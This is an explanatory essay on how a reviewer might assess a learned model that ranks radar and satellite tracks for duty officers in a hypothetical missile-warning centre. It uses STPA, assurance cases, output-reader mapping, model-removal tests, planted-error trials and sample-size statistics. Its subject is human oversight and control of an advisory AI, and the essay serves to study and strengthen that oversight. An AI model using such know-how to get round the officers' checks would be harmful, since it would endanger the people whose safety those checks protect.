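Suppose a contractor installs a learned model in a missile-warning centre. The model lists radar and satellite tracks, most threatening first, for three duty officers, who decide whether to report an attack to the command posts. The contractor claims that the model is separate from all surety-critical functions and supplies a wiring diagram that shows no link between the model and any weapon.

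Even if the diagram is accurate, it does not show the officers, and the model's influence passes through them. A reviewer therefore needs a way to find such routes and record the evidence that addresses each one.

### What the older launch analyses cover

DoD's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) describes two analyses long used in American nuclear safety studies. An inadvertent-launch analysis looks for ways a weapon could launch or release by accident, in normal or credible abnormal conditions. An unauthorised-launch analysis looks for ways people could deliberately launch one before an emergency war order. The text predates the 2014 manual the Pentagon now lists, so a reviewer should check the current wording.

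Analysts usually assess the risk of inadvertent launch with a fault tree or a probability calculation. To draw a fault tree, they start with the unwanted event and work backwards through its possible causes, noting whether each could produce the event alone or only together with others. If an inadvertent launch needed both a stuck relay (1 in 10,000) and a false code (1 in a million), and the two were independent, its probability would be 1 in 10 billion.

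Neither analysis would catch the ranking model, because a launch that the President orders on a false warning is neither inadvertent nor unauthorised. Both analyses also cover only the weapon system, which consists of the missiles, bombs, launch platforms, launch controls and support systems.

A reviewer could draw a fault tree for a different event, such as officers reporting an attack that is not happening. One branch would be "the model ranks a harmless track first", but nobody has a reliable probability for it. The tree also doesn't help the reviewer decide which other branches to include.

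### Mapping control with STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to find accidents in which no component fails. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which was normal. The software followed its specification, interpreted the signal as a landing, and shut down the engines too early.

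An STPA analyst works in four steps:

1. List the events the system must prevent.
2. Draw a map of who or what controls each part of the system, showing the commands they give and the information they receive.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe: by its absence, by being wrong, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by stopping too soon.
4. Look for circumstances that would lead to each unsafe command.

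The US Missile Defense Agency used the method to assess its missile defence system. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) illustrates the method with a fictional interceptor. The interceptor's fire control computer signals the launch station to accept firing instructions if an operator has entered "weapons free" and at least one track is active. Operators choose the rules that make a track inactive, such as a certain time without radar contact. If they switch off all the rules, old tracks stay active forever, and an accidental "weapons free" would then enable firing with no threat in the sky, even with all the components working as designed.

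In the warning centre, the command to examine is the officer's report of an attack. The officer also decides which tracks to keep watching, so the last row of the table covers that decision.

| Unsafe action | What happens | A possible cause with no failed component |
|---|---|---|
| The officer does not report a real attack | A missile appears twelfth on the list and nobody looks at it | Officers read only the top five, because the rest have always been harmless |
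| The officer reports an attack that is not happening | A space launch appears first | The notice announcing the launch went to another desk |
| The officer reports too early | The report goes out before radar could confirm it | The list updates when satellite data arrives and does not show that radar data is still to come |
| The officer stops watching too soon | Attention moves away from a track that is still dangerous | A new track pushes it down the list |

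An analysis of only the model's outputs could easily miss the first row. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies STPA to public-sector algorithms, also counts a person's failure to overturn a wrong recommendation as an unsafe action.

To find the causes, the analyst asks what the officer believes about the system and why. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) suggests looking for missing, late or unclear information, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions. For example, an officer might think the model had examined and dismissed every track near the bottom of the list, when it had ranked some low because it had little data on them.

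Pereira and colleagues point out that STPA has a clear end, when the analyst has examined every control action. But the analyst will miss any control action left off the map. Most of the evidence that STPA beats older methods comes from people who developed or used it. Leveson's criticism that traditional methods consider only failures is a little too strong for inadvertent-launch analysis, which also covers human actions and their combinations with failures. The older analysis can also produce a probability where the failure rates are known, and STPA does not. A reviewer can use both, since the 1996 text encourages other methods of assessment.

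### Writing the claim as an assurance case

An assurance case breaks a general claim into smaller ones and links each to the evidence for it. For the ranking model, the general claim might be that a wrong ranking will not by itself cause the centre to report a false attack or miss a real one. The contractor's diagram supports only the claim in the first row below.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
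|---|---|---|
| No data path runs from the model to a weapon | Inspection and tests of the installed equipment | A cable added during maintenance |
| The reviewer knows everyone who uses the output | Network logs and observation of several shifts | An officer who reads the list to another base by telephone |
| Each user has other evidence that does not come from the model | A trace of every display back to its sensors | A "raw" radar screen that shows only tracks the model has selected |
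| Officers can do the job without the model | A trial with the model switched off | A trial held only on quiet nights |
| Wrong advice rarely changes a decision | Exercises with planted errors | Officers who recognise the planted errors |

In the third column, the contractor must consider how each piece of evidence could mislead. STPA helps fill in the first column, because every unsafe action on the map needs a claim that addresses it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can have much confidence that a safety case covers all the important ones.

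Adelard, the consultancy that reported to Britain's civil nuclear regulator in 2026, describes three claims a developer can make about an AI component's mistakes: the rest of the system can tolerate them, something else will catch them before they do harm, or the AI reduces other risks by more than it adds. The centre is making the second claim, because it relies on the officers to catch the mistakes, although the contractor's word "separated" suggests the first.

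Leveson would probably reject the ranking model before this stage. She argues that AI cannot be adequately trusted and has no place in nuclear command and control. Adelard agrees that an AI component cannot at present match the reliability of conventional software, but thinks some uses may be justifiable if the surrounding system compensates. The disagreement therefore depends on how well the officers can compensate for the model's lower reliability, which the reviewer can partly test.

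Civil regulators are still practising with cases of this kind, so a nuclear weapons reviewer cannot yet copy an established standard from them. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international project that developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors power plants in real time. Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), worked through four industry examples with more than 20 people from ten organisations, but it says the findings are not a formal regulatory position (ONR, 2026).

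### Finding every output and reader

The reviewer first lists everything the model produces. Besides the ranked list, this might include colours, alert tones, a confidence score, log files and an automatic feed to other software. An empty list is also an output, because officers may take it to mean that nothing is happening.

Next, the reviewer finds out who or what uses each output, and what else they rely on. Network logs will show the programs that read the feed, but not a person glancing at a colleague's screen, so the reviewer also has to watch shifts and ask people where their information comes from. The results might look like this:

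| Reader | What comes from the model | What else the reader has | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officers | The ranked list | Separate radar and satellite displays | Independent evidence, if they have time to use it |
| Shift commander | A copy of the list, and the officers' spoken report | Nothing in the first few minutes | The officers' report may only repeat the list |
| Intelligence desk | The top track, copied into an hourly summary | Reports from other agencies | People who read the summary do not know where the track came from |
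| Planning software | An automatic feed of the top track | Nothing | Completely dependent on the model |
| The model's developer | Logs of rankings and officers' decisions | Later confirmation of some tracks | May train the next version on the model's own mistakes |

In this example, the planning software alone is enough to disprove the claim of separation. The contractor could cut the feed, or the software could wait for an officer's confirmed report. If the feed stays, the reviewer should treat the model as part of whatever function the planning software serves and apply that function's criticality level.

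A reviewer can easily overlook the developer because its staff don't make decisions about attacks. But if officers accept a wrong ranking and the developer logs their decision as the correct answer, the next version of the model will learn the mistake. Later tests might not reveal it if their answer keys came from the same logs.

### Switching the model off

In a removal test, crews do their normal job without the model. The test should take place on a training system, and it must remove every copy of the model's output, including the intelligence summary and any screen that displays tracks in the model's order. Otherwise the crew may still be using the model indirectly.

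The centre has to set the pass mark beforehand. It might require crews to identify the threatening tracks within three minutes and miss none. Perhaps every crew manages this with 10 tracks, but half fail with 60. The contractor could then truthfully report that officers can work without the model on an ordinary night. But they would depend on it in a large attack.

Adelard expects people who use AI in nuclear operations to be able, in some sense, to do the task themselves. If they cannot, they will find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong. A failed removal test shows that the model is no longer merely advisory, though it does not prove that the model is unsafe.

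Passing doesn't prove separation either. Crews that can manage without the model may still follow its mistakes when it is on.

### Planting wrong advice

The next test measures this directly by having supervisors replay recorded tracks on the training system with some of the rankings altered. They might put a harmless space launch at the top of the list in one trial and a real missile test in twelfth place in another. A reviewer needs both kinds of trial, because officers who always ignore the model would do well on the first and could do badly on the second.

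To count changed decisions, the supervisors need to know what officers would have decided without the wrong advice. They can give the same tracks to similar crews who see a correct ranking or none. If those crews misjudge a harmless track just as often, the planted ranking is probably not the cause. Officers can also record a judgement before they see the ranking, but this changes how they work and could make them more resistant to the advice than they would be on duty.

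The choice of errors matters as much as their number. Supervisors tend to invent mistakes that they would notice, so the model's own errors are a better source. The reviewer can run the model on thousands of archived tracks, find the rankings that were badly wrong, and use the most believable ones. An organisation independent of the contractor should choose the errors and keep them secret.

### How many trials are enough

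As with the Air Force's limits on accidental activation, a reviewer needs about 3/p trials without a changed decision to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate at which planted errors change decisions is below p. If none of 300 planted errors changes an officer's decision, the upper limit is about 1 per cent. The last column assumes a centre with 15 officers who each face one planted error a month, or 180 a year.

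| Upper limit on the rate, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed with no changed decisions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 17 years |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | Nearly 17,000 years |

If one decision changes in 300 trials, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. Bringing the limit back to 1 per cent takes about 470 trials in total if only one decision changes, or about 630 if two do. The reviewer should fix the number of trials in advance, because a contractor who can keep adding trials until the figures look good will eventually benefit from luck.

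These figures also assume independent trials, and 15 officers who each make 20 decisions do not provide 300 independent ones. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 to 1. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 300 trials are worth only about 62. The upper limit is then nearly 5 per cent, even though no decision changed.

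A contractor might try to reach one in a million by multiplying individual officers' error rates. If each of three officers follows wrong advice 1 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three follow it is one in a million. But the mistakes of officers who share a screen and talk to each other will not be independent. The trials should therefore also test whole crews, using each crew's final report as the result.

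Exercises can therefore support a limit of about 1 per cent, or perhaps somewhat lower with many centres and years of work. They cannot show that officers are as reliable as the Air Force requires its prearming circuits to be. If the centre needs a limit of one in a million, it has to rely on an independent barrier rather than the officers' resistance to advice.

### What exercises cannot reproduce

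Officers usually know when they are in an exercise. They expect an attack at some point, whereas on an ordinary shift they expect none, so they could be quicker to accept a false warning than they would be on duty. But they also know that supervisors may be testing them, which could make them more suspicious. The exercise alone does not show which effect is stronger, so the reviewer cannot simply add a safety margin in one direction.

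Supervisors can reproduce some of the pressure by running trials at the end of a night shift or with several problems at once, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends in general terms. But to make officers believe that millions of people may die in the next half hour, supervisors would have to trick them into thinking an attack was real, which might set off a real alert.

Exercises also leave out most of the context of a real warning. During a crisis, officers would have followed the news for days and might already expect an attack. An exercise can include invented news reports, but the officers have not lived through the events. An enemy might also feed the sensors tracks designed to mislead this particular model, and supervisors can imitate only the tricks they know about.

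The 1 per cent limit therefore applies only to the kinds of error, officers and conditions in the trials. A bad result is more informative than a good one. If officers often follow planted errors when they are rested and aware that they are being tested, the centre has little reason to think they would do better in a crisis.

### When to reopen the approval

Retraining can change the model's behaviour on every track, including tracks unrelated to the reason for retraining. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can make a significant difference, and that a change to any training input is likely to require complete revalidation. Even if the model stays the same, a change in its environment can make old evidence irrelevant. The table shows what each kind of change should trigger at the warning centre.

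| Change | What the reviewer should repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | All tests of the model, and planted-error trials with mistakes taken from the new version |
| The centre adds a sensor, or an adversary fields a new missile | Tests on the new data, and the trace of each display back to its sensors |
| A person or program starts to use the output | The STPA map, the list of readers, and trials that include the new reader |
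| The centre retires or merges a separate display | The trace to the sensors, the removal test and the planted-error trials |
| Managers cut staff or change procedures | The removal test at the new staffing level, and the STPA map |

The older rules would miss most of these changes. Under the 1996 text, the services update their launch analyses periodically and when the weapon system changes. Retraining a model in a warning centre does not change the weapon system, so it would not trigger an update.

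Frequent retraining limits how much each version of a model can be tested. At 180 trials a year, a model that the developer replaces after three months will have been through only 45 trials. Even if no decisions change in 45 independent trials, the upper limit on the rate of changed decisions is about 6 per cent. The developer could release new versions less often, but the model would then take longer to learn about new missiles.

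The contractor would be partly right to argue that the old trials still count, because they measure how officers respond to a wrong ranking and the officers have not changed. But officers may trust a better model more, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old results as supporting evidence and require a smaller set of new trials, using the new version's mistakes, before each release. If officers follow noticeably more of those mistakes than before, the old results should no longer count.

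Some changes happen too gradually for anyone to report them on a particular date. For example, officers come to trust the model, and the mix of tracks shifts as countries launch more satellites. Monitoring in service may detect some of this, but the approval should also have an expiry date, after which the centre must switch the model off unless the reviewer has renewed the approval. The removal test provides evidence of whether the centre could switch it off.
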